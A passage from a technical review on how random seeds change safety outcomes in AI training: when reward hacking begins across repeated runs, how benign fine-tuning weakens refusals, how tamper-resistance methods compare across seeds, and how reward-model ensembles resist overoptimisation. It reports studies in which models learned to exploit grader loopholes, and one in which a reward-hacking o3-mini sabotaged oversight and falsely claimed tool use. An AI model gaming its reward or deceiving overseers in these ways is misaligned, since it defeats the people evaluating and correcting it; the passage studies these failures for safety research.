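*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits this account. The researchers gave the grader a deliberate bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and tested whether the model learned to exploit it. Two of the biases, including self-praise, led to hacking on both datasets. A tone bias did not lead to hacking on one dataset, and a format bias did not on the other. The researchers suggest that in those two cases the model rarely produced the favoured behaviour and might have needed many more steps to find it. However, the study compared biases and datasets, so it does not measure differences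 between seeds.

### Repeated runs of one reinforcement-learning recipe

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, did repeat runs with different seeds. They trained small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems whose graders contained known loopholes. The whole collection has 325 runs of 33 recipes. For each run they recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole:

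t₅₀ = the smallest t for which H_t ≥ 0.5,

where H_t is the share of hacking answers at step t.

Eight of the recipes for the larger model had ten seeds each, and the onset varied considerably between seeds. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two halves and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other, with an average error of 23.5 percent. If onsets follow a bell curve, an error of this size implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly a third of the typical onset, or somewhat more. The two halves also agreed only moderately on how the eight recipes ranked, with a rank correlation of 0.67. A developer who compares two recipes with one run of each would get a less reliable ranking.

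Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset than models that had hacked less. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all shifted the onset. More answers per problem made it come earlier, as expected if the delay comes partly from waiting for a first success.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that contains no neural network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly samples answers and updates the probabilities using rules learned from ten runs of the smaller model. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3 percent, a smaller error than when predicting from five real runs. Simulations of the same recipe differ only because answers are sampled randomly, so this randomness may be enough to produce much of the real spread. The simulator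 was only slightly more accurate than the five runs at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants a safe time to stop.

### Whether runs split into two groups

Feedback of this kind could divide siblings into a group that hacks and a group that does not. Deng and colleagues' results show only a spread in timing, but that can look like two groups to someone who tests only the final checkpoints. Suppose onsets are centred on step 150 with a standard deviation of 50 steps, and hacking takes over within about 10 steps once it starts to spread. If the developer stops every run at step 150, about half the models will hack most of the time, the rest will hardly hack at all, and few will be in between. If the runs continue to step 300, nearly all the models will hack, because those that looked clean at step 150 were only slower to start.

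A lasting split is also possible in principle. Take a model that hacks with probability p and otherwise tries to solve the task, succeeding with probability q. If both a hack and a correct solution earn a reward of 1, a basic reinforcement-learning update changes the log-odds of hacking, on average, in proportion to

p(1 − p)(1 − q).

The push towards hacking is weak when p is small, because the model rarely tries the exploit. It also vanishes as q approaches 1, because a model that solves every problem gains no extra reward from the exploit. A run that masters the task before it finds the exploit could therefore continue without hacking, while another run of the same setup that finds the exploit early may never learn to solve the problems. Both would earn high rewards, so the training score would not distinguish them.

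Researchers have to keep training well past the typical onset to distinguish runs that start hacking late from runs that never do. Deng and colleagues record the final training step as the onset for any run that does not reach the threshold during training. This works for estimating a median, but it groups runs that were about to hack with runs that never would have.

Differences in hacking could also lead to differences in other behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after reinforcement learning on the same programming tasks. The version with a weak grader learned to attempt hacks about 80 percent of the time, while the version with a stricter grader hardly ever tried. Both scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, but the hacking model sabotaged oversight in 32.8 percent of test scenarios, against 10.4 percent for the other.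 It also pretended to have used tools it did not have in 27.1 percent of cases, against 17.3 percent. The two models had different graders, so they are not siblings. Siblings might differ in deception in the same way if only one found an exploit, but Deng and colleagues measured hacking during training and did not test deception or refusal.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in four fields. The run on health advice collapsed, never earned a high reward and showed no misalignment. They report no repeat of that run, and a single failure can't show whether the training setup always fails or whether another seed could have produced a misaligned model.

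## Repeating benign fine-tuning of a safety-trained model

Customers who fine-tune an assistant usually have no harmful examples in their data. An online shop's support conversations, for example, contain neither harmful requests nor refusals. Training on such data, called *benign fine-tuning*, can still make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even if the customer intends no harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models gave more harmful responses on average, though the increase was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data.

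A shop that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on its support conversations would probably not notice if the model stopped refusing harmful requests, because the held-out conversations it tests on contain none. The training data doesn't teach the model to keep refusing either, so two runs that answer support questions equally well may refuse harmful requests at different rates.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

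One explanation is that the gradients from harmless tasks conflict with those from safety examples. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the two mostly point in opposing directions, even when the tasks are mathematics or coding. An update that makes the model better at mathematics would then also undo a little of its safety training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They see this, rather than conflict, as the main cause. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as released, and again after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set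 of added weights. The table gives the attack success rate, here the percentage of plainly harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
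| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

The two Llama versions with extra safety training both had a perfect score of 0 before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, one scored 26 points higher than the other. A model's score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how safe it will be after a customer fine-tunes it.

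The highest figures come from training that also damaged the model's general knowledge. Updating all the weights on 100 examples cut the released Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, a drop many customers would notice. With LoRA the score stayed at 68.2 percent, and the model became no less safe. But LoRA protected the models much less at 5,000 examples. The loss of general knowledge was small there, so a customer could easily miss the loss of refusals.

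To explain the collapse, Guo and colleagues measured how strongly small changes of the weights disturb refusals. They define the disturbance as the average difference (a KL divergence) between the answers that the old and new weights make likely on harmful prompts. For small changes it is approximately

½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + λ₃a₃² + …),

where aᵢ is the distance the weights move in direction i and λᵢ is the sensitivity of refusals to that direction. (The directions and sensitivities are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix.) If a few of the λs are much larger than the rest, refusals depend on a few directions. The largest one made up 49 percent of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest λ in one part of the final layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold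 for science questions.

Other tests suggest that the model can still recognise harm after fine-tuning. Making the fine-tuned model begin its answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one version of Llama and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because those activations almost directly determine the next word, wherever in the network the damage arose.

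Guo and colleagues tested the rival explanation by picking the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning Llama on them still produced attack success rates of 53 to 71 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. A few unusual examples therefore cannot account for all the damage. The experiment does not rule out gradient conflict as a cause, because even the 100 examples that conflict least may still conflict to some degree. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* suggests that nearly every harmless example does.

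The formula also offers a possible reason why siblings may differ. The shop's training data rewards good support answers but does not directly limit a₁, the movement in the most sensitive direction. A run that moves 1.5 times as far in that direction as its sibling causes 2.25 times the disturbance there. Guo and colleagues did not test this. They trained with two seeds and report averages without the spread. They give two figures for what appears to be the same set-up, Llama with 100 random Alpaca examples, and these differ by 0.8 to 3.8 points depending on the version. This hints at modest variation between repetitions, but a proper estimate needs more seeds.

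### Five siblings for each model and dataset

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured that variation. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times, changing only the seed. Every run used LoRA and lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch.

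The researchers gave every checkpoint the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests in each of 44 categories, from insults to financial crime. A judge model decided whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. The *harmfulness score* is the share of requests that received such help, so it resembles a non-refusal rate. They tested every checkpoint at temperature 0 and again at 0.7.

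Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, and with more epochs the score either rose further or stayed at the higher level. The harmless data weakened refusals in all the siblings, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, one sibling scored 0.73 and another 0.82.

It is unclear which versions of the two starting models the experiments used. The paper calls them instruction-tuned, but it links to the pretrained versions, which lack "Instruct" in their names. If the experiments used those, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may come from their learning to follow instructions in the first place. The comparison between siblings would still be valid, but the starting point would differ from the shop's.

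### How much of the gap could be noise

Fraser and colleagues also tested a single set of weights five times at temperature 0.7. The scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the models before fine-tuning. One model answered a request for racist abuse with a rebuke in one run and with the abuse in another. The researchers concluded that a lucky or unlucky test could change how someone interprets the result.

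They cite the gap between 0.73 and 0.82 while discussing the higher temperature, so it includes this sampling noise. With one answer to each of 440 requests and a true score of about 0.78, the standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 440) ≈ 0.02.

The highest and lowest of five scores tend to lie further apart than two scores picked at random. The range of five measurements from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations. Five tests of identical models would therefore have a range of about 0.046 on average, roughly half of what Fraser and colleagues observed.

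Noise alone would produce a range of 0.09 or more in only about one in a hundred such groups of five. But this group was the most extreme of 20 at that temperature (four combinations, five epochs), and noise alone would produce at least one range this large among 20 groups in about one experiment in five. By this calculation, the range is only suggestive evidence of variation beyond noise.

However, this calculation probably overstates the noise because it treats all 440 requests as equally uncertain. Suppose instead that a model always answers 300 of them, always refuses 60, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 80. Its score still averages 0.77, but the standard error falls to 0.01 and the expected range of five tests to 0.024. A gap of 0.09 would then be almost impossible without real differences between the siblings. The strength of the evidence depends on how many requests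 are borderline, and the right way to measure that is to test one model repeatedly.

If the noise is 0.02, subtracting its variance leaves a between-run standard deviation of about 0.03 for this combination and epoch. The typical figure is probably smaller, because the researchers singled out this case as the most extreme.

Testing at temperature 0 does not fully solve the problem. Fraser and colleagues attribute all variation at that setting to the training seed, but Larsen found that some prompts received different labels at temperature 0 even when the weights were fixed. Testing only the most likely answer can also exaggerate small differences between models. If one sibling model would refuse a request 51 percent of the time and another 49 percent, they may give opposite answers at temperature 0, although a customer who samples answers could hardly tell them apart.

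Averaged over five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were always more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have found the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no visible difference.

### Training on the model's own answers

The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as compressing the weights or adding LoRA weights, might damage refusals whatever the data contains. To test this, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. They then trained five siblings on each new dataset as before.

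These models were far less harmful than those trained on the original answers. On the Dolly questions, they were slightly safer than the starting model after one epoch but slightly less safe by the end of training. Most of the loss of safety therefore comes from something about the new answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The control does not show why the original answers do more damage than the model's own. The cause could be their content, their format, or a larger change to the weights. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them produces smaller gradients and probably moves the weights less. Guo and colleagues' account would fit the weight-change explanation. A researcher could separate the three by comparing runs on both kinds of answer after the weights have moved the same distance.

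Fraser and colleagues also checked whether the non-refusals were harmful. They scored answers to hate-speech requests with Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers. Llama's average toxicity hardly changed, although the model refused less often. One of Llama's answers to a request for insults said only that the economy would be a disaster, but the judge still counted it as compliance. Differences in harmfulness scores between sibling models may therefore overstate or understate differences in the harm they could do.

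### Settings that customers choose

A customer who repeats a fine-tune often changes a setting as well as the seed. Earlier studies disagreed about how the number of epochs affects harmfulness. According to Fraser and colleagues, Qi and colleagues saw it fall slightly between one and five epochs, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw it generally rise. Fraser and colleagues ran five seeds for each combination, and their results support a rise or a plateau. These results are more trustworthy because a difference between single runs could come from the seed, but they cover only two small models.

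Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also does less damage to safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorted the Dolly examples into five groups by how much they were expected to weaken safety, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group at several learning rates. At the lowest rate mentioned, 0.00001, even the riskiest group produced an attack success rate of only 13.9 percent. The order of the five groups stayed the same at every rate, so the choice of data and the learning rate both shifted the result in a predictable direction. The comparison did not vary the seed, so it does not show how much the results would differ between runs that differ only in seed.

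Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, but they used different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per update) for the two methods, so LoRA itself may not account for the whole difference.

### When the seed decides which protection looks better

Some training methods aim to make a model's refusals hard to remove through later fine-tuning. Comparing these methods requires two rounds of training, first to protect the model and then to test the protection, and random variation can affect both rounds.

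*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. BECON shapes the model so that training on harmful examples progresses slowly, and RepNoise is meant to disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful material. The researchers protected Llama 2 7B with each method, fine-tuned it on harmful data, which is a harsher test than benign fine-tuning, and measured the percentage of harmful answers to 699 questions. Their main results used one seed, but they repeated two of the comparisons with three seeds.

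| Later fine-tuning | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

After 20 epochs, RepNoise was well ahead on the first seed, but BECON was ahead on the average over three seeds. At the higher learning rate, RepNoise led by almost 25 points on the first seed, but the two averages were practically equal. Measurement noise can't explain these changes, because each score is based on 699 questions and has a standard error of less than 2 points, while RepNoise's scores differed by up to 37 points across seeds. BECON's scores differed by no more than measurement noise could produce.

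The new ranking is also uncertain. RepNoise's mean after 20 epochs comes from three runs with very different results, and the 6.8-point gap between the two methods is smaller than its standard error of about 8.6. The clearest finding is that RepNoise's results were unpredictable while BECON's were steady, which may matter more than the mean to a provider who will release one protected model.

RepNoise had beaten BECON in four of the settings Nguyen and colleagues tested with a single seed, and they reran the two with the largest gaps. They reran none of the settings where BECON had won, although some of those wins were by only a few points and might also change with the seed.

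Harmless data weakened the model's safety less than harmful data did. After ordinary safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 0.8 percent of the questions. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on 1,000 school mathematics problems raised this to about 2.1 percent, averaged over three seeds. The BECON model ended at 1.9 percent. The five methods tested scored between 1.0 and 2.1 percent, too close together to rank reliably with three seeds. The loss of safety was also far smaller than Guo and colleagues found, so knowing that a customer's fine-tuning is benign is not enough for a provider to predict how much safety the model will lose.

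In an earlier case, a software fault hid variation between seeds. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Other researchers later found that its protection after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the data. TAR's developers confirmed this with five shuffling seeds, although the protection was consistent for the first 500 steps. They traced the problem to a data-loading library that replaced the user's seed with a default one, so their original tests had used data orders already used in the model's protective training. A developer who compares seeds should therefore check that the examples arrive in a different order, for instance by printing the first batch of each run.

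### Equal accuracy, different answers

If the shop fine-tunes twice and both models answer the same share of support questions correctly, they can still give individual customers different answers. In Zhou and colleagues' yes-or-no task, equally accurate sibling models disagreed on about one question in twenty. On average, both were right on 82.4 percent of the questions and both were wrong on 12.3 percent. Each model correctly answered about one in six of the questions the other got wrong.

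When accuracy is higher, the disagreement can be larger relative to the number of errors. On a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the siblings averaged 92.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. They disagreed on about 4 percent of the pairs, so roughly a quarter of one model's errors were on pairs its sibling got right. No single seed did best across the 13 tasks, so a provider can't recommend one seed to everyone. More training data was associated with slightly better agreement, but the correlation was only 0.41.

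These are classification tasks, and RoBERTa does not refuse anything, but they illustrate why a stable total can't show whether models refuse the same requests. In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, the two siblings' scores imply that their answers were labelled differently on at least 40 of the 440 requests. The real number could be much higher, and finding it would require the per-prompt profiles.

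### What a provider can promise

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its assistant can't guarantee that the failure rate measured in testing will stay the same after fine-tuning. It can instead fine-tune the assistant several times on each of several typical datasets and publish the distribution of failure rates.

Even five test runs allow a provider to make a limited claim about how a customer's run will compare. If the customer repeats the provider's recipe on the same data, their run has a 1 in 6 chance of being worse than all five, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the worst. With 20 test runs, the chance falls to 1 in 21. But the customer's own data and settings will differ, so the provider also needs to vary these and state the range of datasets, learning rates and epochs that the figures cover.

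Repeating benign fine-tuning costs little compared with pretraining. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 to do so on Dolly, which has longer texts. Five Alpaca runs therefore cost about $87, not counting the safety tests.

Unlike the open models, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini were on average safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, though scores varied widely among the five siblings. According to OpenAI's log, the company evaluated each new model against its usage policies before enabling it. Fraser and colleagues suspect that further safeguards operate during fine-tuning or when the model answers, and they could not separate the effects of these safeguards from those of fine-tuning. Despite OpenAI's evaluation, a version trained on Dolly produced threats and insults of a kind that the researchers had not seen from the original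 model.

A provider needs to test each fine-tuned model to learn how that checkpoint behaves, because a published distribution only describes the spread across runs. The provider can use both. To take invented numbers, it might tell the shop that 20 test runs on support conversations produced failure rates between 1 and 4 percent, with a median of 2 percent, and that it will not enable any model with a measured rate above 5 percent. If the shop retrains next month with newer conversations, the distribution still describes what to expect, but the new model also has to pass the test.

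## Reward models trained from different seeds

Reinforcement learning needs scores for millions of answers, more than people can read. Many developers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. They then train the assistant, which researchers call the *policy*, to write answers that score well. The reward model is trained with its own seed, so a developer who repeats the whole procedure gets a new reward model as well as a new assistant.

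### How preferences become scores

The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a label showing which answer a rater liked better. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to request x, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the rater chooses A, and a lead of three points to 95 percent. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average log probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices.

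The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one request changes no probability. The added amount can differ between requests, so the data leaves one constant per request undetermined. This is harmless when a developer uses a single reward model to choose among answers to the same request, because the constant shifts all their scores equally.

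The arbitrary constant that each reward model can add to all its scores for a request does cause trouble when a developer combines several models. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 12 and 11. The first model's score is lower for both answers, so a rule that takes the lower score ignores the second model, which ranks A above B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removed most of this freedom by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the centre of each request's scores towards zero. A plain average doesn't need this correction for choosing an answer, because averaging the constants shifts every answer's score by the same amount.

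### How a policy finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n selection*, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a request, and the software returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, usually to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. A small λ lets the policy move a long way in search of reward.

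Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. Among 16 answers to the same request, the highest score is typically about 2.5 points above average, but half of that gap is error, so the chosen answer is only about 1.25 points better than average.

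Quality still improves in this example, but in reinforcement learning it can fall while the reward keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*. This can happen because the policy may start writing answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model's errors may be much larger on those answers. The preference data does not fully determine the scores of these answers, so reward models trained with different seeds may overrate different ones.

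### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and which documents the model read, because pretraining ended before one full pass through the corpus. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

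Two of the tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for replies from a digital assistant. The table shows the average accuracy of the 25 reward models at predicting raters' choices on held-out pairs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last two columns show how often two reward models chose the same answer from 16 candidates. All figures except the sizes are percentages.

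| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Same choice, shared pretraining run | Same choice, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 66.7 (0.7) | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 68.5 (0.4) | 57.9 | 41.3 |
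| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 69.2 (0.6) | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Reward models from different pretraining runs had nearly equal accuracy but chose different answers more than half the time, so changing the seed would usually have changed the answer a user received. They still agreed far more often than the 6 percent expected by chance.

Agreement between reward models from different pretraining runs stayed near 40 percent at all three sizes, while agreement between models that shared a pretraining run fell as the models grew. The fine-tuning seed therefore mattered more in larger models, and the additional effect of changing the pretraining run shrank from 25 to 17 points on summaries and from 21 to 11 on assistant replies. Three sizes are too few to show whether this gap would close in a much larger model.

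Two different choices might be equally good, so comparing reward models' scores is more informative than comparing their choices. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore missing from the scores of models from other runs. That share was about the same with only two candidates, but the gap was 0.15 points rather than 0.53 because weaker selection produced a smaller apparent gain. The true overstatement may be greater, since the reward models can share mistakes.

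Reinforcement learning increased disagreement between the reward models. While training policies to write summaries, the researchers sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, fell most when λ was small, and was lower throughout for pairs from different pretraining runs. As each policy moved towards summaries that its own reward model scored highly, reward models with the same accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries increasingly disagreed about them.

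A developer who changes only the fine-tuning seed will probably see less variation than one who pretrains again, as with the refusals that Chang and colleagues measured. But the fine-tuning seed had a much larger effect here than the post-training seed had on their per-prompt profiles, so a developer can't treat it as negligible.

### Four ways to combine the scores

If seeds make different mistakes, a developer can train several reward models and combine their scores into one. Researchers call the group an *ensemble*. Four rules are common:

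- The *mean* averages the members' scores.
- The *median* takes the middle score.
- The *minimum* takes the lowest.
- The *mean minus the standard deviation* lowers the score of answers on which the members disagree.

A hypothetical ensemble of five reward models shows how the rules differ. Answer A is bad, but one model greatly overrates it. Answer B is mediocre. Answer C is good, but one model mistakenly scores it very low.

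| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1.5 from all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The mean ranks the bad answer A above the mediocre B because one large error is enough to raise the average. A policy can therefore exploit an error in a single member. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but a low score from one member is enough to reject a good answer such as C. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean also ranks C below B, and the developer has to decide how heavily to penalise disagreement.

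The median gets all three answers right, but it ignores any two members out of five. If three members score a harmful answer at 3 and two correctly score it at −5, the median is still 3.

### What ensembles achieved

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and 64 candidate summaries, the rate was 85.3 percent on average when a single reward model chose the answer, 87.3 percent using the mean score of five fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0 percent using the mean score of five pretraining seeds. For assistant replies with 32 candidates, the rates were 77.9, 80.5 and 81.6 percent.

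The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. For the best summary ensemble, the win rate ranged from 88.3 percent with the minimum to 90.0 percent with the mean. The two cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for summaries with the smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies after the policy was trained against the smallest reward models. The ensembles average their members' scores. λ falls from left to right, so the policy can change more during training.

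| Reward used in training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With one reward model, quality fell once λ dropped below 0.1. The fine-tuning ensemble delayed the fall and the pretraining ensemble softened it, but neither prevented it. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretraining ensemble's result kept rising as λ fell to 0.01, the smallest value the researchers tried. On summaries at that size and λ, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same (2.37 and 2.36), while one reward model scored 1.73. One would expect this if fine-tuning seeds add more variety in larger models.

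The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might reward the same mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data, to choose between each new answer and one from the starting policy. Ensembles again beat single reward models. Pretraining ensembles were clearly best for choosing among summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for choosing among assistant replies. The PaLM 2 comparison also showed more cases in which training a policy further made its answers worse, so the first evaluation had probably missed some of the damage.

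### A more hopeful result with a synthetic standard

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) came to a much more positive conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, varying only the fine-tuning seed. The five reward models in their ensemble had the same pretrained weights, training data and settings. The seed changed only the order of the data and the initial weights of the small output layer that produces the score.

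The researchers used an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as a stand-in for the truth. This "gold" model chose between pairs of answers, and the much smaller ensemble members learned from its choices. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The researchers then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers or trained policies for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

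In best-of-n selection with reversed labels, the gold score eventually fell when the researchers used the mean of the ensemble's scores. It did not fall when they used the minimum or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75 percent higher than the average single reward model's in this setting, and up to about 30 percent higher with clean labels.

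In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it entirely only with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Adding a fourth ensemble member to the original three helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

Both groups found that ensembles beat single reward models. They disagree on whether an ensemble can solve the problem, probably mainly because they count different things as errors. Coste and colleagues define quality as the gold model's score, so if the gold model overrates long answers, they would count a policy that writes longer answers as improved. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also read the policies' outputs, so they could count it as a fault when a policy overused a habit that raters slightly liked.

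The reversed labels also suit an ensemble because they are random, so they do not lead every member to overrate the same kind of answer. Human raters' mistakes may follow a pattern, such as preferring confident answers, which a reward model can learn whatever its seed.

Training length may explain more of the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each value of λ, while Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence during training. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy at a given distance from its starting point may not yet have found the highest reward available there, so measurements taken during training can miss exploits that further training would uncover. Neither study reran the other's experiment with just one of these differences removed, so they don't show how much each difference contributes.

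### Faults that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that their best ensembles did not prevent. One was writing replies as lists. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, or against any of three of its members, about half of the replies were lists.

Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the posts. Raters had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer and copied only slightly more. On a third task, which rewarded news summaries for agreeing with the article, the policies learned to write very short summaries and leave out numbers, because a summary that makes few claims rarely contradicts its source. This happened with every reward model, and ensembles of either kind helped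 little.

The reward models were trained on answers in which these features were moderate. When the policy went far beyond that range, they all extrapolated in the same direction. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but still be far too confident about answers unlike the training data. Part of the problem is what D'Amour and colleagues call structural, so changing the seed does not help.

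### How much independent information five members provide

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared errors limit an ensemble. Let J be the number of members and eⱼ the error of member j. Assume that every error has variance σ² and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

Var(ē) = (1/J²) × [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

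The first term in the square brackets adds up the members' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances of all J(J − 1) ordered pairs. With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent members that would do equally well:

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

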